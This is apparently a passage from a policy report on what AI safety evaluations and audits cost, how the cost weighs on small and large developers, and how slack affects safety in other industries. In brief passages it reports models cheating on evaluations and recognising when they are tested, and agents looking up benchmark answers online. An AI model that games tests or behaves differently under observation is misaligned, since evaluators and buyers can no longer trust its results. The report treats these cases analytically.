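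Tests that need scarce experts are harder to make cheaper. Evaluators still rely heavily on manual work by specialists to find out whether a model would help a beginner create a dangerous pathogen. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, judge that this cost could be manageable for a large firm but prohibitive for a smaller one.

The price of an outside audit depends on how much the auditor checks for itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance and give what they call loose estimates of their cost:

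- *Level 1* costs about $300,000 to $600,000. It matches the most thorough current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system.
- *Level 2* costs about $1 million or more. The auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company.
- *Levels 3 and 4* would cost several million dollars a year. Auditors do not yet have the methods to carry them out, but at the highest level they could rule out serious deception by the company.

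These estimates are for developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best available. An independent test of the small company's benefits assistant could be much narrower and cheaper. Prices may also change if demand grows faster than the number of qualified evaluators.

The developer also has to do work that the fee does not cover. For a deep audit, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to a model's internal workings, training process and governance records, and to interview staff. The developer has to protect this material, for example by letting a few auditors read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Lawyers have to draft the agreement, engineers have to set up the access and managers have to make time for interviews. Most of this work is the same however much the developer sells. General security certifications that a government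 buyer may also want, such as FedRAMP for cloud services and CMMC for defence contractors, are a separate expense.

A developer can save money by giving evaluators less access, but this weakens the test. Axios reports that outside researchers often share one connection to a model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, so they cannot run large evaluations before release. To learn about such limits, a buyer would need to ask how long the testers had and what they could access, not only whether an outside party tested the model.

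Documentation costs less per sale when a company can give the same documents to several buyers, as the September GSA clause allows contractors to do. A company with no compliance staff still has to take someone off product work to write them.

### Repeat tests and delayed sales

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often. They suggest examining slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, less often. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger a new review, and automated monitoring would cover smaller changes.

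Splitting the work this way could save a small firm a lot of money. Suppose the $150,000 test in the invented tender consists of $100,000 for examining the company and $50,000 for testing the product. Repeating the whole test for each of four releases a year would cost $600,000. If the buyer accepted one examination of the company and four product tests, the firm would pay $300,000.

The firm could also release fewer updates, but its product might then fall behind its rivals'. A company that builds on another provider's model may not have that choice, because the provider decides when to update the model.

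Delay is the one cost in the table that clearly grows with sales. Suppose a 30-day test holds back a product that would bring in a tenth of its developer's annual revenue. The test would delay about $82,000 for a developer with revenue of $10 million, and about $82 million for one with revenue of $10 billion. The share of revenue is the same, but the larger sum gives managers a strong reason to shorten the test. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, while frontier developers race to release new models.

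Most of the delayed income may still arrive. A large developer can usually wait for it, but a small one may need it to pay next month's wages.

### Fixed cost as a share of revenue

A simple way to compare the burden on two firms is to divide the fixed cost, F, by each firm's annual revenue, R. The next table shows F/R for four costs. The last, $5 million, illustrates what "several million" might mean for a deep audit.

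| Fixed cost (F) | F/R with revenue of $10 million | F/R with revenue of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $800, one agent on selected benchmarks | 0.008% | 0.000008% |
| $300,000 to $600,000, a level 1 audit | 3% to 6% | 0.003% to 0.006% |
| $1 million, the low end of a level 2 audit | 10% | 0.01% |
| $5 million, a deeper audit | 50% | 0.05% |

The same cost is a thousand times as large a burden for the smaller firm. If both firms had a profit margin of 20%, a $1 million audit would take half the smaller firm's annual profit. The larger firm would have to spend $1 billion on testing to give up the same share.

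The larger firm probably needs more testing, in which case the comparison exaggerates the difference. But if the larger firm bought the $5 million audit and the smaller firm the $1 million one, the smaller firm's burden would still be 200 times as large.

O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average US firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. If the smaller developer spent all its $10 million of revenue on wages, that share would be $134,000, less than half the lowest estimate for a level 1 audit.

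The $800 benchmark run, at the low end of the range, would be a negligible expense for either company. Small firms are at a serious disadvantage when a buyer demands expert work or a company-wide audit, but much less so when the buyer accepts standard automated tests.

### When a test is worthwhile and when it is affordable

F/R shows how heavy a cost is, but a firm deciding whether to pay for a test also has to consider the contracts it might win. The test is worthwhile if the expected profit from those contracts exceeds its cost:

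*number of bids × chance of winning each × profit margin × contract value > cost of the test*

As a hypothetical example, suppose a test costs $1 million and makes a developer eligible for contracts worth $10 million each. The developer earns a 20% margin before paying for the test, or $2 million per contract, and has a 30% chance of winning any contract it bids for.

1. With one bid, the expected profit is 0.3 × $2 million, or $0.6 million. This is less than the cost of the test, so the firm should not buy it.
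2. With two bids, the expected profit is $1.2 million, and the test is just worthwhile.
3. With three bids, the expected profit is $1.8 million, which leaves an expected gain of $0.8 million.

This calculation assumes that every buyer accepts the same test result. If each buyer demanded its own $1 million test, testing for three bids would cost $3 million, while the expected profit before testing costs would be $1.8 million. More bids would increase the loss, because each would cost $1 million and bring in $0.6 million on average.

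It also assumes that the test is a floor, so the firm cannot win without it. If the test is a discriminator, the firm should count only the improvement in its chances. For example, if the test raises its chance of winning from 20% to 30%, the test adds $0.2 million of expected profit per bid, and the firm would need more than five bids to justify it.

A test is affordable if the firm can pay for it before the revenue arrives:

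*free cash + money it can raise in time ≥ cost of the test + extra running costs while it waits*

A developer might plan to bid for all three contracts but have only $0.5 million in free cash and no lender. The test would be worthwhile, with an expected gain of $0.8 million, but the firm could not begin it. If waiting for the results also costs the firm $100,000 a month for three months, it needs $1.3 million and is $0.8 million short.

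A lender could reasonably refuse. If the outcomes of the three bids are independent, the firm has about a 34% chance of winning none (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). It would then have spent $1 million on a test result that it cannot sell to anyone else. A large developer could absorb that loss and keep bidding, but it might put the small firm out of business.

A frontier developer that wants only one of the contracts can afford the test, but its expected loss is $0.4 million. If it has already run the test for another reason, the extra cost is close to zero.

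The buyer can change both calculations by choosing a winner before the test and making the award conditional on passing. The developer then pays for the test only if it is chosen, so the expected cost of one bid falls to $0.3 million, half the expected profit. The chosen developer still has to find $1 million, but a lender may be more willing to lend against a conditional award than against a 30% chance of one. The buyer then risks having to restart the purchase if the chosen developer fails the test.

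### Will AI make compliance cheap?

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to do much of this work. Developers are building agents that can do a growing range of tasks on a computer, and many compliance tasks can be done entirely on one. An agent could attack another model to find its weaknesses, run safety benchmarks, write reports, track rule changes and answer regulators' questions. The cost of reaching any given level of safety assurance should therefore fall.

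They propose delaying some AI laws until this has happened. In their example, a law on powerful models would take effect only after an official found that an automated tool could identify the models the law covered. The tool would have to be available to every affected firm for at most $10,000 per evaluation, with error rates of at most 1%. The numbers are illustrative and the proposal concerns regulation, but a buyer could put the same kind of condition in a tender.

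A $10,000 test would remove most of the financial difficulty in the worked example. One bid would be enough to justify it, and the firm with $0.5 million could pay for it without borrowing. For a company with $10 million in revenue, F/R would be 0.1%.

There is already some evidence that automation saves labour. Besides shortening the set-up, Kapoor and colleagues used language models to help inspect records of what the agents had done. The records contained about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, far more than people could have read. They found that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online and that a data leak had invalidated one set of results.

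Even with all this software, the leaderboard's runs still cost about $40,000 in computing, and an automated judge adds its own fees. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce research papers. Grading each attempt costs $66 with a small model and about $830 with a stronger one. A developer that uses the small model to save money may get less reliable grades.

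O'Keefe and Frazier themselves list costs that would remain. Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, sometimes needs people to think of new kinds of attack. An agent that works only on a computer cannot guard a data centre. A mandatory waiting period takes as long however good the software is. A rule that made developers wait six months before distributing a model would be hardest on those with little cash.

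Local knowledge may also be hard to automate. In the Nigerian study, the expert's review mattered most for genuine bank messages that look odd to anyone unfamiliar with Nigerian banks. Two of the six models misclassified 48.5% of the legitimate messages even after receiving instructions about Nigerian institutions. Using either model to label the test would have introduced the same errors into the answer key. These were fairly cheap models, and more capable ones might do better, but someone would still have to check their labels.

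Automated tests also have to work on models that may behave differently when they recognise a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat in evaluations and learn to tell when they are being tested. If the developer runs the testing tool, a buyer that wants independent evidence still needs someone to check that the developer used it properly. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny legal protection to firms that gave such a tool incomplete or misleading information. They also want several competing suppliers of these tools, since a few dominant suppliers could keep prices high.

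The predicted saving depends on buyers asking for the same amount of evidence as before, but they may ask for more tests if testing becomes cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in benchmarking, where total costs stayed level or rose even as the price of reaching a given score fell, because people wanted better models and those models used more computing.

Cheaper testing tools in two years will not help a developer whose tender closes in six weeks. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this timing problem for laws, so they want legal requirements to take effect only once the cheaper tools are available. That delay is risky because dangerous AI abilities could arrive before the software that makes testing for them cheap.

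If costs fall, they will probably fall for large developers too, so the gap in F/R may not narrow. A small firm could still benefit more, because the absolute price is often what stops it from testing. The developer with $0.5 million in free cash cannot afford a $1 million test, but it could afford a $100,000 one.

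## Does slack help firms meet costly safety demands in other industries?

Factories, mines and airlines usually have more injuries and accidents when they are short of money, though the effects are mostly modest. Some results show the opposite, especially when researchers measure slack as cash in hand or study booms, which bring in money but also make slowing down expensive. This research does not cover AI developers, and it mostly concerns how firms handle safety in general, which may differ from how they respond to a customer who demands proof of safety.

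### When spare money should make a difference

The developer in the earlier example had only $0.5 million in free cash for a worthwhile $1 million test. If lenders could judge the expected gain as well as the developer can, and charged a fair price for the risk, the developer would borrow the rest and run the test, so its lack of slack would make no difference. Slack matters when something prevents the loan, or when nobody can say with confidence what the test is worth.

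A lender may refuse a loan because it cannot check the developer's estimate of its own chances of success. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) point out in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that earlier debts are also an obstacle, because interest payments use up cash and existing creditors' claims make it harder to raise new money.

Managers also find it hard to show investors what safety spending achieved, because its benefits arrive slowly and serious accidents are infrequent. A firm with money to spare can go ahead without proof, but one that has to cut something this quarter is likely to start with spending whose benefit it cannot demonstrate. A buyer that makes a test a minimum requirement removes some of the doubt about the test's value, but the developer still has to pay for it.

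According to Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, limited liability may also play a part. The owners of a company close to bankruptcy have little left to lose, so if an accident would bankrupt the company, most of the loss would fall on other people. The owners therefore have less reason to pay to prevent it.

### The argument that slack protects managers from pressure

Spare money can also make it easier for a firm to refuse a buyer's demand, because the firm can survive losing the contract. Weng and Yang (2022) report that opponents of slack worry managers will use it for their own ends. *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1997) reports a similar complaint, that slack weakens the incentive to innovate and encourages wasteful research.

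One view is that debt should make firms safer. Cohn and Wardlaw trace the idea to Michael Jensen, who argued in 1986 that debt disciplines managers. A firm that is always short of money may have to run efficiently to survive, and well-run operations may injure fewer people.

Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve found some support for the argument in airlines' fleet decisions. According to INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious highly profitable ones*, underperforming airlines were more likely to replace aircraft to try to improve safety. Prosperous airlines reacted less because they could survive a scandal. But Gaba and Greve do not claim that less profitable airlines are safer. They acknowledge good evidence that an airline's safety record worsens when its margins are low, so a struggling airline may respond strongly to safety problems and still have more of them.

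Pressure from lenders seems to do the opposite of what Jensen's argument predicts. Loan agreements usually contain conditions called covenants, such as a limit on total debt, and creditors gain power over a firm that breaks one. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that the resulting pressure to cut costs made workplaces less safe. Pressure from creditors is a poor guide to the effects of pressure from buyers who demand safety tests, because creditors want repayment rather than testing.

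### What the usual ratios miss

Researchers still rely on the kinds of ratio that Marlin applied to manufacturers. Naibaho and Hardiata, for example, used one ratio for each kind of slack in a study of 678 South-East Asian companies from 2019 to 2023. Each ratio can mislead:

| Ratio | Kind of slack | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Current assets ÷ current liabilities | Available | Payments due more than a year ahead, such as the later years of a cloud-computing contract |
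| Overheads ÷ sales | Recoverable | Whether the overheads are excess. Safety staff often count as overheads, so a firm that hires testers can appear to have more slack |
| Debt ÷ equity | Potential | Whether anyone would lend. A firm that every bank has turned down has no debt, so it appears to have plenty of room to borrow |

Company accounts also describe the whole firm on a single date. They may show ample cash in December even though the firm had none in June, when the tender closed.

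Some researchers measure slack by profit, assuming that a profitable firm has money left over. But the firm may have paid the profit out to shareholders or committed it to a new plant. Heubeck and Ahrens (2024) note that the limited research on slack and companies' environmental and social ratings concentrates on financial resources, and that earlier studies looked at either liquid resources or absorbed ones, such as excess staff. This research therefore gives little guidance on whether a firm would do better with only idle engineers or only spare cash.

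### Money and workplace injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw provide the broadest evidence on safety outcomes. They matched the accounts of 2,251 US firms to 43,721 yearly injury records from the firms' workplaces between 2002 and 2009. Where they had several years of records for a workplace, they compared it with itself over time, so that a permanently dangerous production line would not distort the result.

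When a firm's debt rose by about 22 percentage points of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries rose by 5.6% the following year. In a workplace of 1,000 people, that is about two more injuries than the average of 41. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. Injuries did not predict later debt, which makes it less likely that the cost of accidents led firms to borrow.

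The evidence for cash is weaker. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Cash-rich firms may have fewer injuries because of some other lasting difference, such as better managers.

To get closer to cause and effect, Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

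- *A tax holiday.* A US law of 2004 let companies bring foreign profits home at a one-time tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, a windfall for firms that had such profits.
- *The financial crisis.* Firms with a lot of debt due in 2008 had to repay it when new loans were hard to get.
- *Oil prices.* When oil became more expensive, oil companies had more cash to spend on their workplaces outside the oil business.

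Injuries fell when firms gained cash and rose when they lost it. Cohn and Wardlaw calculate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%, but the changes they observed could be much smaller. The tax holiday reduced injuries by about 2.4%. The 8.7% estimate based on it assumes that a windfall more than three times as large would have had a proportionately larger effect.

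Each test also has a weakness. In the crisis test, the firms with debt due were in different industries from the comparison firms, and their injury rates had been following a different trend. The oil test covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 firms. When Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces within the same industry, the effect of the tax holiday was no longer statistically significant in one of their two models. Their best argument is that all three tests show the same pattern, because a hidden factor would have to produce it in three unrelated events.

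Higher costs may have a similar effect to lost income. Michael Davies, R. Jisung Park and Anna Stansbury studied minimum wage increases across California from 2000 to 2019. A 10% increase raised injuries among low-wage workers by about 4%, according to Upjohn Institute's *Higher minimum wages bring an unexpected cost* (2026). This is weaker evidence about slack, since employers may have asked workers whose pay rose to work faster, as well as spending less on safety.

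An older study by Filer and Golbe (2003) appears to contradict these results, finding that firms with more debt had *fewer* violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw attribute this partly to the study's design, because the sample was small and the analysis did not account for lasting differences between firms. The measure may matter more, because Filer and Golbe counted violations that inspectors recorded. A firm can save money in ways that injure people without breaking a rule that inspectors check, for instance by supervising new staff less. A buyer that relies on documents could miss such a cut in the same way.

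### When a boom brings in money but leaves less time

In mining, high prices make work more dangerous even though they bring in more money. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that short-term rises in world metal prices substantially increased both injuries and breaches of safety rules at US metal mines. When metal is expensive, an hour of training costs more in lost output. Safety+Health's *Employers choose production over safety when business is good, Yale researcher says* describes an employer who could now afford a safer drill press but would rather run weekend shifts and put off safety training.

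Charles and colleagues then isolated the effect of cash by looking at companies that mine several minerals. If the price of copper rises, for example, such a company's copper mine will be busy, but its zinc mine may have more money to spend without facing more demand for zinc. Injuries fell at mines that, like the zinc mine, belonged to a company benefiting from a price rise in a different mineral.

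Cash alone improved safety, but at mines with both extra cash and pressure to produce, the pressure outweighed the benefit of the cash. This may explain why studies of profit and safety disagree, since profit often rises because of higher demand, which also adds pressure to produce. The cash result comes from large companies that can move money between their mines, so it may not apply to an independent mine that receives a grant or a loan.

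### Airline profits and accidents

Rose followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her main financial measure was operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. A 7.6 percentage point increase in this margin predicted 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the early-1980s accident rate, this would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

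Accidents are rare, so the estimate is imprecise. Rose's basic result is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. It became larger and more precise when she compared each airline with its own record over time. That counts against the explanation that good managers produce both profits and safety, because management quality that stays constant at an airline would not affect such a comparison.

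The link between profit and accidents was strongest at smaller airlines, and large ones showed no clear link. Rose also examined incidents (hazards that stop short of an accident) at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Each additional percentage point of margin predicted 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but higher margins went with more reports at large ones. Rose suggests that smaller airlines may have had more freedom to vary their safety spending, and that regulators may have watched the largest more closely. She left out commuter carriers for lack of data, so even her "small" airlines were among the larger firms in the industry.

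Rose found the results for the measures closest to slack difficult to interpret. Small airlines with more working capital (current assets minus current liabilities) reported *more* incidents, and she got similar results with the current ratio. Airlines have some discretion over what they report, and a safety-conscious one may report a larger share of its incidents, so more reports could reflect either more hazards or fuller reporting.

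Peter Madsen's 2013 study of 133 US airlines covers a later period, 1990 to 2007, and contradicts Rose on airlines in financial trouble. He found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, in either direction. An airline close to its goal might be tempted to save a little on safety to reach it, though accident figures cannot confirm that motive.

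Much of the conflict probably arises because Rose measured how profitable an airline was, while Madsen measured how far it was from a goal. An airline whose margin falls from 12% to 8% has missed its goal badly but still earns far more than a rival that is on target at 2%. Rose would expect the first airline to be safer because it earns more, and Madsen because it is further below its goal. They would disagree about an airline that falls from 2% to a heavy loss, which Rose would expect to be less safe than the on-target rival and Madsen would expect to be safer. Changes in the industry could also matter, since most of Rose's data predate the 1978 deregulation of US airlines.

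### Spending on safety and on experiments

Evidence on safety spending itself is scarce because companies generally do not track it. Cohn and Wardlaw could give only examples. The drilling company Patterson-UTI estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, about 7% of its total income. US investigators partly blamed the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 employees, on a decision not to replace a worn valve while the company was cutting costs. These cases show that safety spending can be large and that cutting it can be dangerous, but they do not show how much more a firm spends when it has more slack.

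Research on innovation offers a rough substitute for direct evidence, because experiments, like safety tests, cost money now and may produce nothing. In *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) argue that innovation rises with slack up to a point and then falls, because departments with too little slack lack the resources to experiment, while those with too much become careless about which projects they continue. Their data cover 264 departments, but these all belong to two multinational companies and may share habits that other firms lack, so the study is a narrow basis for a general rule.

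Other studies find differently shaped relationships between slack and performance. *Organizational slack* found a U-shaped relationship among 529 Taiwanese technology companies from 1997 to 2005, with firms that had a middling amount of slack performing worst. *An empirical analysis of the curvilinear relationship between slack and firm performance* also found curves among US firms, but most of the turning points lay beyond the amounts of slack that firms actually had, so in practice more slack usually helped or usually hurt, depending on the measure.

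These two studies looked at the performance of whole companies, while Nohria and Gulati looked at innovation within departments, so the results may not conflict. Still, the results make it unwise to assume that a developer has a known "right" amount of slack, above which its managers will stop paying attention to safety.

### Ratings and certificates

Profitable companies also get better ratings for social responsibility. In *The Corporate Social Performance-Financial Performance Link*, Waddock and Graves (1997) studied 469 large US companies that an independent firm had rated on eight subjects, including products, employee relations and the environment. Companies with a higher return on assets in 1989 had better ratings in 1990, and the relationship was highly significant. It was weaker for return on sales and return on shareholders' equity. Company size made no significant difference, which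 fits the idea that spare resources matter more than scale.

The researchers interpret the result as support for the slack explanation, but they never measured slack directly. Causation may also run both ways, because better ratings in 1990 predicted higher profits in 1991 on two of their three measures. They call this a possible "virtuous circle". They also admit that some companies may have done just enough to look responsible.

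A good overall social rating may not show which areas a company spent money on. Melo (2012), in *Slack‐resources hypothesis*, studied 624 US companies from 2001 to 2007 and again found that financial performance predicted later social performance. But companies put their slack into particular areas, including product issues, rather than spreading it across everything the ratings covered. A rich developer might similarly pay for attractive safety documents or a popular research programme and neglect the test a buyer needs.

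Certificates are less directly related to safety outcomes. An environmental management system is a set of policies and procedures for controlling a firm's effects on the environment, and ISO 14001 is the international standard for such systems. Darnall and Edwards (2006), in *Predicting the cost of environmental management system adoption*, surveyed organisations that had recorded their adoption costs over three years. Costs varied among facilities and among three types of ownership. Darnall and Edwards tried to explain these differences by the facilities' capabilities and resources.

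This approach is useful for thinking about AI developers because it treats the cost of compliance as partly dependent on the firm. A developer that already keeps good test records will pay less to produce the same file. But a survey of adopters leaves out firms that found the system too expensive to adopt, which are the firms most likely to have lacked slack.

If slack helped a firm get ISO 14001 certification, that would show that the firm could pay for it, but not that the firm polluted less. Delmas and Toffel (2008) reported a lack of consensus on whether the standard was effective.

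### Which findings apply to AI testing

Firms short of money cut spending whose benefit is slow and hard to prove, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI developers. A safety evaluation that finds no serious fault may have been worth its cost, but a manager will struggle to show that. A developer short of money is therefore more likely to cut tests that no customer has asked for than a test that decides whether it can bid.

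The mining results suggest caution in assuming that the richest developers can most easily meet testing demands. Rapid growth brings them cash but also makes delaying a release more expensive, much as high commodity prices make it more expensive to stop work at a mine. A developer could therefore have more money for testing but give its testers less time.

For AI companies that raise money by selling shares instead of borrowing, the results on cash windfalls should be a better guide than those on debt, although manufacturers in 2004 are still only loosely comparable to AI companies.

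The injury survey differs most from AI evaluations in what researchers can count. Employers had to log injuries after they happened, and people generally agree on what counts as an injury such as a broken arm. AI evaluations try to find hazards before they cause harm, so a developer that tests more will usually find more. If researchers judged developers by the number of hazards found, the most careful one could look the most dangerous. Rose had the same difficulty with incident reports. A low number could mean a safe model or a superficial test. To learn whether slack improves AI testing, researchers would have to compare the effort before release, such as testers' hours, how much access they had and which tests they ran.

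An AI developer also has less financial reason to spend spare cash on safety than an employer has to prevent workplace injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury cost the employer about $99,000 through factors such as higher wages, insurance and lost production, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. By contrast, a cyberattack carried out with an AI developer's model mostly harms other people. Spare money may therefore lead to less safety work in AI than in a factory, unless a buyer or a law gives the developer a reason to do more.

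## Do better-funded AI developers test more?

Better-funded AI developers generally publish more safety testing than smaller ones, but there are large exceptions, and the available evidence cannot show that funding causes the difference. The most useful comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gave seven outside experts public documents and survey answers dating up to 3 June 2026, and the experts graded nine developers from A to F.

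The separate grade for risk assessment is more relevant to a buyer's test requirement than the overall grade, which includes subjects that have little to do with it, such as lobbying and the treatment of whistleblowers. The risk assessment grade covers tests for dangerous abilities, testing by outsiders before release, independent review of the developer's own tests, and rewards for people who find faults.

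### How the nine developers compare

The nine companies report their resources differently, so any comparison is rough. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the best recent figure is the revenue run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's had passed $40 billion, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026).

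Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams can draw on much larger businesses. Tom's Hardware (2026) put the combined 2026 investment plans of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at about $725 billion. xAI has very large computing resources, including Colossus 2, which the research organisation Epoch AI ranked first among operating AI data centres in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026).

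The next table sets these figures beside the institute's findings. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Developer and model | Resources in 2026 | Outside testers named | Risk areas with published results, out of 5 | Risk assessment grade | Overall grade and score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Run rate above $65 billion (July) | 1 | 5 | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
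| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Run rate above $40 billion (August) | 5 | 4 | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Shares in the $725 billion of planned investment | 3 | 5 | C+ | C (2.01) |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Shares in the $725 billion of planned investment | 8 | 4 | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | – | None commissioned | 0 | F | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | Part of the Alibaba group | None disclosed | 0 | F | D- (0.87) |
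| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Largest operating AI data centre (September) | None disclosed | 4 | D- | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek, V4 | – | None disclosed | 0 | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | – | None disclosed | 0 | F | F (0.33) |

The five risk areas are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, deceptive behaviour, and manipulation of people. A developer counts as covering an area if it published any relevant test, however superficial.

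The three developers with the best grades for risk assessment are all very well resourced. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral are much smaller companies, and none of them published results in any of the five areas. Among these six alone, money looks like a good predictor of testing.

The other three developers fit the pattern less well. Alibaba Cloud belongs to one of China's largest technology groups, yet it published no more about dangerous abilities than the small developers did, and its overall score was almost the same as Z.ai's. xAI published some results, but one reviewer found "gaping holes" in its assessment, including the lack of any data on automated AI research.

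Meta named more outside testers than any other developer but received a D+ for risk assessment. Anthropic named only the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for this model and received a C+. The number of testers is therefore a poor guide to quality. One evaluator with weeks of access to a model could learn more than several who can only send it messages.

None of the smaller developers has a strong record. Anthropic comes closest to being an exception, with a higher overall score than Google DeepMind, but it is small only compared with companies like Google. Its sales are running at $65 billion a year, while the four companies in the Tom's Hardware figure planned to invest an average of about $180 billion each.

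Scores can also change much faster than resources. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, xAI scored 1.17 and Meta 1.10. By July 2026, xAI had fallen to 0.65 and Meta had risen to 1.32. xAI was not short of money in those months. But it stopped answering the institute's survey, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so part of the fall may reflect changes in the information the experts had and the indicators they used.

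### Why nine developers cannot settle the question

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if the richest developer also tests most, the second richest tests second most, and so on down the list. It is −1 if the order is exactly reversed. For *n* developers, the formula is:

*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))*

Here *d* is the difference between a developer's rank for money and its rank for testing. The correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level with eight developers, the number in the 2025 edition, or about 0.70 with nine.

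One exception can be enough to miss that mark. Suppose that eight developers line up perfectly, except that the richest tests least:

1. The richest developer is first for money and eighth for testing, so its *d* is 7 and its *d²* is 49.
2. Each of the other seven moves up one place for testing, which adds 7 to the total.
3. The sum is 56, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 56) ÷ 504, or about 0.33.

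A researcher would then find no significant relationship, even though seven of the eight developers were in perfect order relative to one another. Failing to find a relationship in so small a group is therefore weak evidence about whether money matters.

The institute's grades also cannot show whether a lack of $150,000 stops a company from testing, since they compare extremely rich companies with fairly well-funded ones. The institute selects developers mainly because they have highly capable models or continue to invest in them, and it includes none like the 40-person developer in the invented tender.

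Funding and testing could also rise together without either causing the other, because both increase with a model's capability. Customers and investors pay for more capable models, and governments and developers have more reason to test them for dangers. OpenAI, for example, treated GPT-5.5 as having reached its "High" level for biological and cyber risks, so it had stronger safeguards to test. A developer with a weaker model would have less money and less to test.

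Frontier developers also get some of the best outside testing without paying the evaluators. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no financial ties to UK AISI, the US government's CAISI or the evaluator METR, though it gives all its testers credits for using its models. Government testers concentrate on models that might be dangerous, so a small company with an ordinary model would probably have to pay for similar testing.

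### What developers disclose

The table records what developers disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice and cannot verify individual companies' claims. Brundage and colleagues add that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of an evaluation or reveal whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result.

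Developers have considerable control over what outsiders learn from tests. OpenAI makes the final decision on what its system cards include from evaluators' reports, and evaluators need its approval to publish the results of pre-release tests. Google DeepMind also decides what its model cards contain. Both companies pay some of their testers but say that payment never depends on the result.

Chinese developers may test more than their published results suggest. Chinese rules require security assessments and filings with the authorities, so a company may give officials information that it never publishes. But the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers the most dangerous abilities, so a developer that publishes no result may have tested privately or not at all.

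California's Senate Bill 53 should provide better evidence about large US developers. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and gives government bodies power to check their claims. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

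A developer could truthfully answer the last point by saying that none took part. The law will make it easier to see which large developers pay for outside tests, but it does not require them to pay for any. It applies only to developers above a certain size, so it will add little to what is known about small ones.

### Telling unwillingness from inability

Cheap safety measures help separate the two explanations. A rich company that omits a test costing millions may have judged the price too high, but lack of money is a poor explanation for omitting a measure that costs almost nothing.

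OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards on all five questions in a biological-risk challenge. xAI pays up to $20,000 for reports of ordinary security flaws but expressly excludes model behaviour and AI safety. xAI already has the money and a system for handling reports, so it could choose to pay for reports of safety faults too.

Answering the institute's 35-question survey took even fewer resources. Z.ai returned it, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. A company might have other reasons for not replying, such as a lawyer's advice to say as little as possible. Mistral, which releases models that users can download and modify, objected to the method rather than citing a lack of resources. It told AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report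 Warns*.

A written policy also costs little. OpenAI said it had no written rule requiring it to tell an outside authority if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Z.ai, which has far fewer resources, said it had one. Both statements are self-reported, and having a rule does not prove that a company would follow it.

A lack of money is also unlikely to be why the largest developers go without independent review. None of the nine mentioned an outside review of the quality of its internal model evaluations. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a fairly deep audit would cost $1 million or more, and $1 million is about 0.0015% of Anthropic's annual run rate. A shortage of qualified auditors, or reluctance to let them see confidential material, would be a better explanation.

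The same applies to human uplift trials, in which researchers compare how well people perform a potentially harmful task with and without an AI model. No developer reported a trial for its model in the table. But Anthropic had run trials for its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, and an earlier Google model was part of a laboratory trial that an industry body helped to fund. These companies can evidently pay for such trials. They may have lacked time before the next release, or decided that the earlier results still applied.

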